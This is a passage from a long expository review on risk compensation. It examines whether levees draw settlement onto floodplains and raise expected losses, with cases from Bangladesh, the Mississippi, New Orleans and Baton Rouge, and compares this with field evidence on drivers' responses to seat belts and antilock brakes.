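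Mård, Di Baldassarre and Mazzoleni used satellite images of lights at night to estimate how the average distance between settlements and rivers changed over time in 16 countries, and compared those changes with flood damage. According to Uppsala University's *Catastrophic floods can trigger human resettlement away from rivers* (2018), societies with little protection tended to move further from the river after a catastrophic flood, while highly protected societies showed no significant change. This suggests that levees keep people near rivers as well as attracting them there. However, highly protected countries also tend to be rich, with expensive buildings near the water, insurance and public money for repairs, and any of these could also explain why people stayed. Because the images record brightness, they can also miss a poor household that moves and exaggerate settlement around a lit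 industrial estate.

The Jamuna River in Bangladesh allows a closer comparison because it has an embankment along its right (western) bank, built in the 1960s, but none along its left. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, studied a rural area on each bank and two towns on the protected side, Sirajganj and Gaibandha. They used census figures going back to 1901 for the towns, and satellite images from 1989 and 2014.

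Density rose on both banks, but more on the protected one. Sirajganj and Gaibandha had grown at similar rates before the embankment was built, but afterwards Sirajganj, which has the stronger defences, grew much faster. Ferdous and colleagues report that the towns' growth rates diverged after the embankment was built in the 1960s, but that it was raised and reinforced at Sirajganj only in the 1990s. Something other than the stronger levee may therefore have contributed to the gap.

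They also checked the result on another pair of districts. Protected Shahjadpur had 1,730 people per square kilometre and was adding 22 a year, while unprotected Nagarpur, across the river, had 1,100 and was adding 10. These figures imply densities of about 1,070 and 800 at the start of the 30-year comparison, so Shahjadpur was already more crowded. It then grew by about 62 percent and Nagarpur by 38 percent, which left Shahjadpur with about 18 percent more people than if it had grown at Nagarpur's rate. Even if the levee caused all of that difference, the extra growth is far below what would cancel the benefit of a reasonably effective levee.

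### Which came first, the levee or the growth?

A town that has already grown is more likely to demand a levee, but officials also protect places they expect to grow. Suppose a new bridge is about to make a riverside district attractive, and the city builds a levee there because it expects thousands of houses. A researcher who compares the district with its unprotected neighbours will find that the district grew much faster, but the levee may not have caused any of the difference.

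Checking whether the houses or the levee came first doesn't fully establish whether the levee caused the settlement. The economists Kydland and Prescott argued in 1977 that people may build on a floodplain because they expect the government to protect them once they are there. Those houses predate the levee but wouldn't exist without the prospect of it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count them as growth that the levee didn't cause.

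Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, test this argument on the Flood Control Act of 1936, which led the US Army Corps of Engineers to build embankments and floodwalls protecting about 5 percent of the country's land. Their working paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, follows census tracts in 59 metropolitan areas from 1940 to 2010. In 1940, the neighbourhoods that later got levees had cheaper houses, lower population densities and larger Black populations than other neighbourhoods, and they lay closer to the level of the nearest stream. A raw comparison of protected and unprotected tracts could therefore understate the levees' effect, because the protected tracts started at a disadvantage. It could also overstate the effect if the government built levees where a neighbourhood was already improving or where other investments were due.

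To deal with this, Ouazad and Kahn compare each tract with its own past and with other tracts in the same county and decade, which removes fixed differences between neighbourhoods and the effect of any county-wide boom. They then narrow the comparison to tracts within a mile, or as little as a quarter of a mile, of the edge of a leveed area. The ground rises gradually across that edge, but the land's official status as "protected" ends abruptly there. As a further check, they repeat the comparison where the tracts on the two sides don't differ measurably in height above the nearest stream.

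House values rose in protected tracts in every version of the analysis. In the county comparison, the gain was 14.6 percent by 1960 and later shrank to 8.9 percent. Near the boundary, houses on the protected side were worth 15 to 21 percent less than those on the other side in 1940, but later matched or exceeded them in value. The population results are much less certain. The county comparison shows more people and housing in protected tracts for about four decades after the act, but fewer by 2000 and 2010. The boundary comparisons, which Ouazad and Kahn prefer, mostly show protected tracts becoming denser throughout. This is the best attempt so far to follow a large levee programme over several decades, but it leaves uncertain whether more people ended up behind the levees.

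The boundary design also depends on the physical risk of flooding being nearly the same on both sides of the line, so it isolates only how people respond to land being called safe. That response is close to what Tobin and Burby worried about. The design does not capture how people respond to the land actually flooding less often.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared the pace of house-building before and after new levees with the pace in areas without them. They estimate that a new levee raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 percent, and that the effect gradually weakened but lasted for decades. Because the study compares each area with its own past, areas that had always grown quickly don't distort the estimate, but areas that were about to grow faster for some other reason would still distort it.

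In both designs, construction that has only shifted location can also look like growth. For example, two neighbouring districts might each gain 100 houses a year until one gets a levee and builders put 20 houses a year there that they would have built in the other. The protected district then gains 120 a year and the unprotected one 80, a gap of 50 percent, although the total hasn't changed. Comparing building rates also doesn't show whether the move puts those 20 houses in more danger, which depends, as in the section on models, on where they would otherwise have stood.

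Even at face value, a 50 percent increase in the rate of building is much smaller than a 50 percent increase in the number of buildings. A district whose housing stock would have grown by 1 percent a year grows by 1.5 percent instead, and after 40 years it has about 22 percent more houses than it would have had. In a boom town the rates might be 3 and 4.5 percent, which would lead to about 78 percent more houses. In the invented floodplain in the section on models, property had to reach 2.8 times its original level to cancel the levee's benefit, so neither district would come close through induced growth alone. But if a levee prevented only a third of the average loss, 50 percent more property would be enough to cancel its benefit, and the boom town would exceed that. Georgic and Klaiber conclude only that development may partially offset the reduction in risk.

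House prices in England show the same pattern as those in the United States. In *Assessing the economic benefits of flood defenses*, Beltrán, Maddison and Elliott matched over 12 million sales to 1,666 flood defences built between 1995 and 2014, and tracked price changes when the same homes were resold. Prices in towns rose by more than 12 percent where the researchers could locate homes most precisely. Buyers evidently believe in the defences, and higher prices give developers a reason to build. Not all of the increase adds to the potential flood loss, because much of the value of a safer location is in the land, and a flood ruins floors, wiring and furniture but leaves the plot in place.

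### Losses in a flood that gets past the levee

In August 2017, the Jamuna reached a record 20.84 metres above sea level at the Bahadurabad gauge, 22 centimetres higher than in 1988. This allowed Ferdous and colleagues to compare deaths in the same flood under different levels of protection. In both comparisons, the death rate was higher in the better-protected area. The numbers of deaths in the last column are calculated from the published rates and the populations in the 2011 census.

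| Area | Protection | Population | Deaths per 100,000 | Implied deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirajganj town | Stronger levee | 160,000 | 2 | About 3 |
| Gaibandha town | Weaker levee | 68,000 | 1 | About 1 |
| Rural Gaibandha | Levee | 111,000 | 3 | About 3 |
| Rural Jamalpur | No levee | 146,000 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

The finding rests on roughly nine deaths. One more death in Gaibandha town would have raised its rate above that of Sirajganj. In the rural pair, if there were five deaths and the levee made no difference to anyone's chances, the protected area would still have had three or more of them over a third of the time, given its share of the population. Ferdous and colleagues say that the differences are limited and that readers should treat the results with caution.

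Water covered similar proportions of the protected and unprotected areas, 59 and 55 percent, so a wider flood on the protected side doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers didn't know how many people lived in the parts that flooded. The areas also differ in other ways that could affect survival. In Gaibandha town, 74.5 percent of people could read, compared with 63.2 percent in Sirajganj.

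A death rate measures vulnerability, not exposure, so the worst loss could grow even if the rates were equal. Ferdous and colleagues add that the protected areas suffer less damage from ordinary floods each year and have grown more economically. About 42 percent of people in the protected rural area had electricity, twice the share across the river. None of this suggests that the embankment raised the expected loss, and the residents may well be better off with it.

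They also retell a much deadlier case. In 1964 the village of Char Jabbar, also in what is now Bangladesh, got new levees, and many people moved in behind them. In November 1970 a tropical cyclone drove water over the levees and killed about 6,000 people. This order of events matches the failed-levee effect, but the case lacks a count of how many people moved in because of the levees, or how many the same cyclone killed in similar villages without them.

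### Higher expected losses without any growth

The clearest evidence that a levee can raise someone's expected loss comes from a study that used the same buildings in every simulation. Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA*, simulated floods around the Sny Island levee system, which covers 459 square kilometres beside the Mississippi in Illinois and Missouri. They modelled floods with return periods of 2, 5, 100 and 400 years, with and without the levees, and allowed the levees to fail.

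Overall, the levees prevent about $51 million of damage a year, most of it to farming and a small number of low-lying properties. But UC Davis reports that the risk of flood damage was higher with the levees than without them for up to a third of the homes behind them and 22 percent of the commercial buildings.

This seems to contradict the earlier arithmetic, in which every owner behind a levee became safer. That arithmetic assumed a flood that gets past the levee does the same damage to a house as it would have without the levee. At Sny Island it does more damage. The levees confine the river, and Pinter and colleagues found that they raise flood levels by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 metres. When a levee gives way, the water arrives suddenly and from a greater height.

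In an invented example, a house stands on a slight rise. Without levees, ordinary floods never reach it, and the 1-in-100-year flood puts a few centimetres of water on the floor and does $20,000 of damage, an expected loss of $200 a year. With levees, the 1-in-100-year flood breaks through at a higher level and does $80,000 of damage, which raises the expected loss to $800 a year. The levees quadruple this owner's expected loss without preventing any floods at the house. A neighbour on low ground, whose house used to flood every five years, benefits greatly. A district can contain both kinds of house, so its total expected loss can fall while many of its residents become worse off.

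As with the narrowed rivers described earlier, the extra harm comes from the water. A researcher who sees unusually heavy damage behind a failed levee in a town that has grown may therefore wrongly blame all of it on the growth.

The same levees raise floodwater in neighbouring areas, by up to 8 feet at the town of Hannibal, Missouri, and a full estimate would subtract the resulting damage from the $51 million saving. The break-even growth depends on both the saving and the average damage that still occurs behind the levees.

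### New Orleans

People built the levees around New Orleans over more than 200 years, mostly on low land reclaimed from marsh. The port, fishing, gas and tourism drew residents and businesses as they grew, and by 2005 the urban population was almost 500,000. The soil is soft and compressible, and much of it sank under intense development. More than half of the ground behind the levees ended up below sea level, in places by 10 to 12 feet. These figures come from *New Orleans Levee System (Louisiana, 2005)*, a summary on a website about dam and levee failures that was peer-reviewed by an engineer from the US Army Corps of Engineers. Development behind the levees therefore increased the hazard as well as the exposure, because the same breach now let in deeper water.

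Federal censuses counted about 628,000 residents in New Orleans in 1960 and about 485,000 in 2000. This decline doesn't fit neatly with the usual account that better protection drew more people into danger. If later levees induced growth, it must have been in particular areas, such as lower ground within the city or suburbs outside its limits. White found people in New Orleans already living and working below the level of the river in 1945, so a good deal of the exposure was much older than the defences that failed.

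In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina drove a storm surge into New Orleans's levee system, and about 50 sections gave way. Over 1,800 people died, though that figure is usually given for the whole hurricane, which also struck Mississippi. The damage cost many billions of dollars, and over half of the city's population was displaced long-term. The federal government has since spent more than $15 billion on rebuilding and upgrading the defences.

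At 46 of the breaches, water came over the top of the levee and then washed it away. The other four were on the drainage canals inside the city, where thin concrete floodwalls on top of earth levees failed before the water reached the top of the walls. These four accounted for about 75 percent of the deaths.

Three of them failed in the same way. The rising water pushed against the wall and opened a gap between its buried part and the soil in front. Water ran down into the gap and pressed on the levee from inside, effectively splitting it, until the back half slid away. Engineers had seen such a gap open in a full-scale load test years before, but they didn't recognise that it could bring down a levee, and the design standards of the time didn't mention it. At the fourth site, water seeped through a permeable layer under the levee and carried the soil away.

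Many of the deaths required both faulty engineering and overbuilding, so the disaster can't be divided into three quarters caused by the first and one quarter by the second. Engineering determined whether the water got in, and the number of people in its path depended on settlement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the people who died near the canals lived there only because of the levees. Sound walls would have saved everyone who died near the canals, and never settling the land would have saved that half. The shares of deaths that could have been prevented by removing each cause add up to more than 100 percent, because deaths that required both causes count toward both shares. The 75 percent figure also covers only deaths, and the share of property damage could be quite different.

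How much of the disaster is attributed to engineering failure and how much to settlement depends on the alternative it is compared with. Compared with the same city behind walls that held to their full height, engineering failure accounts for most of the deaths, and levee-induced growth for none of the difference. Advocates of better levees usually have this comparison in mind. If the alternative is a Mississippi delta where nobody had ever built a levee or drained a marsh, settlement accounts for nearly all of the loss in the low districts, since hardly anyone could have lived there. This second comparison is the relevant one for the failed-levee effect, and by it New Orleans is probably an example. But a delta without levees would also have lacked a major port for two centuries, and anyone who uses this comparison to argue against levees has to count the value of that port as a loss.

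For policy, the most useful alternative lies between these two. It is the city with the defences it had when the federal government began its last major round of hurricane protection, and without any building the new ones encouraged. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it would take a map of what people built and when, a judgement about which buildings would have gone up anyway, and a simulation of Katrina against the older levees. Without these, no one can say what fraction of the loss came from growth that the protection induced.

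Even the 46 breaches from overtopping were only partly due to an unexpectedly large storm. The surge was no rarer than a 1-in-50-year event in some parts of the region and close to a 1-in-500-year event in others. Some levees had sunk below their intended height, others were built of soil that washed away easily, and planned sections remained unfinished after decades of piecemeal funding, leaving gaps in the line. Residents who trusted the system to perform as planned were relying on protection that in places did not exist. The National Flood Insurance Program unintentionally supported that trust. Developers kept the profits from building on risky land while the public bore much of the flood loss. Evacuation plans were weak and largely untested, and served elderly and poor residents worst.

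## What people do after a levee has failed

Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, decades before Katrina. Louisiana's governor vowed that nothing like it would happen in the state again, according to a note on flood memory from the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague. A disaster on that scale gives residents good reason to leave, because it shows them that the danger is real and destroys the houses that made staying cheaper than moving. If enough people left, each failure would undo some of the growth that the levee had encouraged, and the levee effect would partly correct itself.

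Hardly any studies look at what people do after levee failures specifically. Most cover floods in general, including many in places with few defences. A National Academies committee on dam and levee safety could not find a comprehensive list of levee failures in the United States.

### Do flooded places stop growing?

Collenteur and colleagues first compared counties across the United States and found that those with more property damage from floods also had more population growth. They then examined one reach of the Mississippi and the land that the 1993 flood had covered there, and found no significant relationship between flooding and growth. In the raw figures, however, growth slowed just after the flood and sped up about a decade later.

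The county result doesn't show that floods attract people, because growth can itself cause the damage: a county that is adding houses quickly has more to lose when the river rises. Counties are also large enough that a family can move from the riverbank to a hill ten miles away and still be counted in the same one. The Mississippi pattern fits the idea that people became afraid and then forgot, and Collenteur and colleagues connect it with similar explanations in earlier work. But it comes from one flood on one stretch of river, and their population data come from the US census, which takes place only every ten years, so the 1990s figures mix three years before the flood with seven after it.

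Collenteur and colleagues called their work an initial attempt, and it leaves open whether people learn from floods. Later writers have cited it with more confidence. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, describe it as proof that flooded areas grew significantly more slowly than their neighbours after 1993, but the study did not show this.

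In *Integrating climate change induced flood risk into future population projections*, Shu, Porter and colleagues (2023) studied census blocks, which in a town may be no bigger than a city block. They matched blocks where the share of properties at risk of flooding was about three times the state average with blocks in the same state that had similar incomes, house values and jobs but less flood risk. Between 2000 and 2020, the riskier blocks mostly grew more slowly or lost people. A county can therefore gain residents while its most flood-prone blocks lose them, which would help to explain why Collenteur's county figures show the opposite.

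The headline figures from this work, growth 2 to 7 percent lower, are projections that Shu and colleagues made by applying the historical relationship to forecasts for 2053. In blocks with above-average exposure to the 5-year flood, this changed a forecast gain of 5.8 percent to a loss of 1.4 percent. In blocks with above-average exposure to the 20-year flood, it lowered forecast growth only from about 10 percent to 8.6 percent.

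The pattern isn't uniform. In Miami-Dade County, forecast growth rises with flood risk until about 7 to 10 percent of a block's properties are at risk, then falls. The initial rise may be because people like to live near the water. In Cincinnati, more exposed areas are more likely to grow. Matching also controls only for differences that researchers have measured. Still, the finding fits the levee effect fairly well, because the study's flood maps take existing defences into account, so a sound levee moves a block out of the group that grows slowly.

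### Cities that come back

Economic activity in cities seems to relocate very little after very large floods. *Flooded Cities* (Kocornik-Mina, McDermott and colleagues, 2020) used satellite images of lights at night to track economic activity in 1,868 cities affected by 53 floods between 2003 and 2008, each of which displaced more than 100,000 people. The lights dimmed by 2 to 8 percent in the year of the flood, depending on the method, and typically recovered within a year. Low-lying districts recovered as fast as the rest, although their chance of a large flood was 4.9 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent for districts more than 10 metres above sea level.

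The exception was districts that had been dark in 1992, and so were probably new. Their lights dimmed more after a flood and stayed dim for longer. Newcomers may have had more to learn about the local river, or they may have invested less there. To separate these explanations, Kocornik-Mina and colleagues looked at districts that had been dimly lit in 1992, where investment was also low but people had lived for longer. Floods had a weaker effect there than in the dark districts, which suggests that learning matters. The effect was still slightly larger than in the average district, so existing investment probably matters too.

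Most of these cities were in developing countries, and few could have afforded strong defences. This seems to conflict with the study of 16 countries in the previous section, in which poorly protected societies did tend to move away from rivers after a catastrophe. Both studies could be right, because one measured brightness within cities and the other measured distance from rivers across whole countries, but neither result is reliable enough to base a policy on.

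### How long people remember

The longest record comes from the Czech lands. Fanta and colleagues studied 1,293 towns and villages founded shortly before or after seven extreme floods of the Vltava river between 1118 and 1845, and measured each site's height above the nearest stream. Settlements founded in the 25 years after a flood stood higher than those founded in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years, founders returned to roughly the old height, and new sites stayed at that level for the following two generations. In the town model described earlier, memory halves about every twelve years, so a little under a quarter of it would remain after 25 years.

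The study's comparison group is weak because new settlements outside the Vltava basin moved uphill even more than those inside it. Fanta and colleagues suggest that the same floods struck much of Central Europe, which is plausible but would leave them without an unflooded region for comparison. Averaged over the seven floods, the share of new settlements inside the mapped flood zones also didn't differ significantly before and after, so some founders may have built higher but still inside the flood zones.

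Fanta and colleagues think that memory of a flood fades because the eyewitnesses die. That is doubtful as a full explanation, since someone who was 15 at the time of the flood was only 40 when new settlements began to move back down. As Fanta and colleagues acknowledge, the founders may also have remembered the flood and decided that living close to water was worth the risk.

### Why small floods restrain building more than one disaster

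Someone who lives for ten years on land that floods, on average, every fifth year has an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one flood there. For a 1-in-100-year flood the chance is under 10 percent. Where floods are frequent, nearly every owner, and many buyers and lenders, will have recent experience of one, and nobody has to rely on a grandparent's story. (The laboratory experiments on rare losses, described later, test this kind of learning directly.)

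People who remember past floods may still prefer a site that rarely floods. If a flood destroys 5 percent of a house's value every five years, the average cost is 1 percent a year. If a flood destroys half the value once a century, the average cost is half a percent a year. A buyer who understood both risks would pay more for the second house, even though its worst flood is ten times as bad. Outsiders also tend to share the cost of rebuilding after a major disaster, which makes returning even cheaper.

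Residents' existing expectations also matter. In the working paper *Weather Shocks, Housing Prices, and Population*, Petkov (2018) followed American communities that flooded once between 2003 and 2013. Most of the floods were minor, with 95 percent affecting no more than about 1 percent of homes. In communities with a history of flood losses, one more small flood changed neither the population nor house prices. In communities with little such history, the population fell by 1.2 percent and yearly growth was then 0.6 percentage points below the earlier trend, enough to leave the community about 6 percent smaller after ten years. Those losses came in communities that had been growing. In those that had not, people stayed but house prices dropped by close to 4 percent.

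Shu and colleagues found the slowest growth where floods are most frequent, which seems to contradict this, but they compared different places, whereas Petkov compared the same place before and after a flood. Where floods are familiar, prices and population have already adjusted, so people learn nothing new from another one. A town behind a levee has little recent flood history, and Petkov's evidence suggests its residents may well react when water gets in. It is unclear whether the reaction would last through a large, publicly funded reconstruction.

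Frequent floods don't always restrain building. The Amite River, near Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had four major floods between 1972 and 1983. According to *Floods Collide with Sprawl in Louisiana's Amite River Basin*, urban land uses in the region more than tripled over that decade. *Can Public Policy Perpetuate the Memory of Disasters?* (Colten and Grismore, 2018) reports that floods had affected 29 of the 33 residential developments built in Baton Rouge between 1970 and 1984. The 1983 flood damaged more than 5,300 houses and cost $171 million. A larger flood in 2016 damaged more than 92,000 houses and cost $8.7 billion, though the 2016 totals include neighbouring river basins, and the water at one gauge rose more than 1.5 metres higher than in 1983.

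Officials there had not forgotten the danger. Planners warned against building on flood-prone land months before the 1983 flood, and a state study repeated the advice in 1987. But suburbs still spread towards the river because of cheap land, new highways, population growth and white flight from the city. Remembering floods is not enough to restrain settlement if officials have no reason to refuse it, and parish governments wanted the taxes.

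### Building the levee higher

Raising the levee is the obvious response to a failure, because it protects the people already behind it and requires none of them to move. Stronger levees often perform better. According to the National Academies committee, water breached or overtopped 40 of 229 federal levees (17 percent) and 1,043 of 1,347 others (77 percent) in the Midwestern floods of 1993. The two groups were in different places and faced different flood conditions, so construction quality may not explain the whole gap.

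On the Mississippi, settlers' own levees failed repeatedly, and in the late 1800s the US Army Corps of Engineers began a line of levees from Cairo, Illinois, to the river's mouth. Scientific American's *Levees and the illusion of Flood Control* recounts how the flood of 1927 broke or overtopped levees on a vast scale. Di Baldassarre and colleagues describe how this sort of history can lock a region into depending on its levees. Protection attracts property, and the extra property makes the next increase in height pass a cost-benefit test. Each increase can be sensible at the time, but the region ends up with a densely built floodplain and a large structure that it must maintain indefinitely.

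Raising a levee can also push water onto neighbouring districts, which then have a reason to raise theirs. *Flood Your Neighbors*, a conference paper, presents a theoretical model in which neighbours' levees influence a district's choice of height more strongly where floods are more likely. Residents may end up paying for extra height that mainly offsets the effect of the levee across the river.

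### Reducing what stands in the way

Land-use limits directly reduce exposure to floods. For most of the Baton Rouge region's history, settlers avoided the riskiest land, and Colten and Grismore judge the floods of that period inconsequential. This is weak evidence that limits work, since the region also had far fewer people then. The new districts in *Flooded Cities* suggest that limits will work best early, before much investment ties people to a site.

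Keeping flood-prone land undeveloped hurts landowners, who can't build, and families looking for a cheap house. A 1965 public report on East Baton Rouge suggested that flood risk cost owners more by keeping land off the market than through flood damage. Building rules are a milder alternative. From 1993 the parish required new houses to stand two feet above the expected height of the 100-year flood. This made them much safer but didn't protect older houses or reduce runoff from new suburbs. Another rule required owners to rebuild badly damaged houses a foot above the record flood. Within weeks of the 2016 flood, the parish council declared it too extreme to count as the record and kept the much lower mark of 1983. A local newspaper reported that more than 32,000 homes could stay at ground level. Their owners avoided a large bill soon after the flood, but they or later buyers still bear the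 risk of flooding.

People can instead lower the water by giving the river more room. UC Davis lists levee setbacks (moving the levee back from the bank), bypass channels and levee removal among the options, and the Netherlands has done similar work under its Room for the River programme. edie's *River defences worsen flooding* summarises a comparison of American rivers that gives the idea some support. Flood levels have risen on the heavily engineered lower Missouri and middle Mississippi, but not on the upper Missouri, the Meramec or the Ohio at Cincinnati, where people have built much less. These rivers also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how far levels would fall if engineers moved the levees back. Farmers would often lose the most, since they benefit most from levees like those Pinter and colleagues studied at Sny Island.

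Risk-based insurance charges each owner a premium that matches the expected damage. In principle, this removes the incentive to build where somebody else will cover the loss, but there is little direct evidence that it gets people to move. Petkov found that communities with a history of floods bought more insurance and received 23 percent more in payouts for the same total damage, but concluded that this experience made them better insured, not necessarily safer. Accurate premiums also require accurate maps, and a federal audit that Petkov cites found that only 32.5 percent of American flood maps adequately identified the risk in 2011.

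Existing owners would bear much of the cost. If a premium rises by $1,000 a year and buyers discount future costs at 5 percent, the house loses about $20,000 in value the day the new rate takes effect. An owner who bought in good faith behind an accredited levee may be unable to afford to stay or to sell. A government could protect such owners by paying them a fixed sum while still charging the full premium, which would avoid hiding the risk from the next buyer.

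Engineers can also decide in advance where the water will come in. They build one stretch of levee lower than the rest and armour it, so that an extreme flood spills over there without washing the levee away. The nearest large example used deliberate breaches instead. During the Mississippi flood of 2011, the Corps of Engineers broke open levees to let water into floodways, areas set aside to take it, and this relieved the main levees below St. Louis. The National Academies committee records no direct deaths from that flood and no breaches in federal levees other than the deliberate ones. One success can't establish how much the floodways contributed, but the approach makes sense as long as the flooded land holds far fewer people and much less property than the land it protects. The people who live and farm in the floodway lose their homes or crops to protect others, and a fair scheme would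 pay them for it. It would also have to keep new building out of the floodway, which may lie dry for decades and seem safe to build on.

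## Field studies of people given safety equipment

Much of the direct evidence on risk compensation comes from roads and racetracks, because researchers can follow thousands of drivers and occasionally assign safety equipment at random, which is hardly possible with levees. Estimates of how much of the equipment's safety benefit is lost to riskier behavior range from no detectable amount to all of it.

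### Peltzman's projection

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in cars, including seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and penetration-resistant windshields, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. To judge whether the rules had saved lives, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without them. He fitted an equation to death rates from the years before the rules, using factors such as income, speed and drinking, and projected it forward. Actual deaths were close to the projection. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

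Peltzman argued that drivers have a demand for risk, and that extra deaths among people outside cars offset the lives saved inside them. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, countered with several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among occupants in crashes. Those studies don't settle the matter, because seat belts can save people in crashes even if the people wearing them crash more often.

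The projection is the weaker point. Suppose 50,000 people would have died in some year without the rules, and the rules saved 5,000 of them, so 45,000 died. If the equation projects only 45,000 deaths without the rules, the rules appear to have had no effect, and drivers wrongly appear to have cancelled the benefit. An error of 10% is easy to make when extending a trend over several years.

Later estimates varied considerably. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. In several papers from the early 1990s, however, Garbacz reported that higher seat-belt use was associated with no reduction in deaths, or even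 with an increase. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, considered the offset important but could estimate it only imprecisely.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests of this kind found some offsetting behaviour but used aggregate data, such as national totals. Totals can't show whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who changed how they drove. Using data on individual drivers, the researchers found that safety-conscious people were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but they found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers trade the added safety for faster trips, though the result could also mean that the devices did little to begin with.

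### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts protect only the people wearing them. If belted drivers become careless, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should rise even while deaths inside cars fall. Cohen and Einav (2003) tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, using data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. States passed their belt laws at different times, beginning with New York in December 1984. Observers at intersections counted how many people in front seats wore belts.

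People have more reason to wear seat belts where roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison between states links higher belt use to more deaths, both inside and outside cars. To avoid this bias, Cohen and Einav compared each state with its own past, and then looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. In that analysis, each 1 percent rise in use went with about 0.13 percent fewer deaths in cars and had no significant relationship with deaths outside them. The researchers think the same bias explains why some earlier studies found compensation.

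Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal road safety agency expected 5,536. They attributed the difference to how the agency measured the effect of belts, but perhaps fewer lives were saved because people drove more carelessly when they wore belts.

By a rough calculation from their figures, crashes would have had to rise by about 9 to 14 percent for carelessness to explain the whole gap in lives saved, and deaths outside cars would presumably have risen by a similar amount. The best estimate is that those deaths fell slightly, and the top of its margin of error is a rise of only about 6 percent. Carelessness therefore can't easily account for the whole gap. But a 6 percent rise in crashes would still cancel a third or more of the benefit, so the data are consistent with a substantial partial offset.

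Some states let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, a rule known as primary enforcement. In one version of the analysis, deaths among people outside cars rose by about 9 percent in states whose first belt law allowed this. The increase disappears when the equation uses death rates instead of their logarithms, and Cohen and Einav do not explain it.

In the discussion paper *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these results and added 22 years of data. They found that primary laws reduced deaths among occupants by 5 to 9 percent. Most versions of their analysis showed no change in deaths outside cars, but when they gave more weight to populous states, those deaths rose in three of four versions after a state upgraded from a weaker law to primary enforcement.

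The longer series also addresses the concern, raised in the section on models, that a study may end before people have adjusted. Occupant deaths fell by roughly 5 percent in the year a primary law took effect, and after four years or more they were about 8 percent below their level before the law. If drivers had been gradually offsetting the benefit by taking more risks, the later reduction should have been smaller.

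### Antilock brakes

An antilock braking system (ABS) stops the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. It helps a driver avoid a crash, whereas a seat belt helps only once a crash has begun. ABS also makes braking late and following closely feel safer, and both save time.

The best-known experiment on risk compensation took place in Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with and without anti-lock brakes (ABS). *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that they were testing a prediction from Wilde's theory, that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run because it does not change how much risk drivers will accept. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had about the same overall accident rate but different kinds of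 accidents. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what ABS could do in certain conditions.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that careful drivers chose the better brakes, but the trial was still imprecise. An earlier analysis of German crash records had predicted that ABS on every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. If each group had 400 accidents, for example, chance alone could hide a true reduction of nearly 14 percent. "No difference" is therefore compatible with drivers completely offsetting the benefit of ABS, but also with a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. The behavioural data, gathered at least two years after the accident data, make compensation more believable but don't show how large it was.

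*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) gives the Munich result some support. It reported that taxi drivers in Oslo followed the vehicle ahead more closely if their cabs had ABS.

American crash records seemed at first to show the same thing nationally. In cars with ABS, fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads fell by 24 percent, but fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28 percent. The federal road safety agency spent several years looking for the cause. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) reviews that work and adds an experiment.

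Compensation was an obvious possible explanation. In one test, drivers who had heard about the benefits of ABS and practised hard braking with it drove faster on a closed course than drivers with ordinary brakes. But these drivers had been taught about their brakes, and the track had no other traffic, so driving fast had little downside. The agency's researchers next measured speeds on public roads in Ohio and used licence plates to identify which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS went slightly faster at every site, though the difference was not statistically significant.

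Mazzae and colleagues lent identical Chrysler sedans to 12 commuters for two months each. They disabled the anti-lock brakes for one of the months by removing a fuse, and hid every logo and dashboard light that would have revealed the system. They told participants that the study concerned data-collection equipment. Instruments in the car recorded speed, braking, steering and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and none of these measures differed significantly between the two months. Younger and older drivers did differ, which shows that the instruments could detect large differences in driving style. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a small change in behaviour.

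Many of these drivers may never have thought about their brakes, and drivers who don't know they have ABS can't deliberately take more risks because of it. In the agency's telephone survey, 18 percent of drivers didn't know whether their car had ABS, and 65 percent of those with ABS had received no instruction about its benefits before driving the car.

Some drivers may not brake hard enough to benefit from ABS, which could explain the disappointing crash figures without any recklessness. When experimenters on a test track pushed a foam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers, 69 percent of those on dry pavement didn't brake hard enough to activate ABS or lock the wheels. TRL, a British transport research organisation, reported more accidents among older men and women driving cars with ABS, and suggested that younger men might be physically better able to use it. Crash totals can look the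 same whether drivers get no benefit from ABS or offset its benefit by driving faster.

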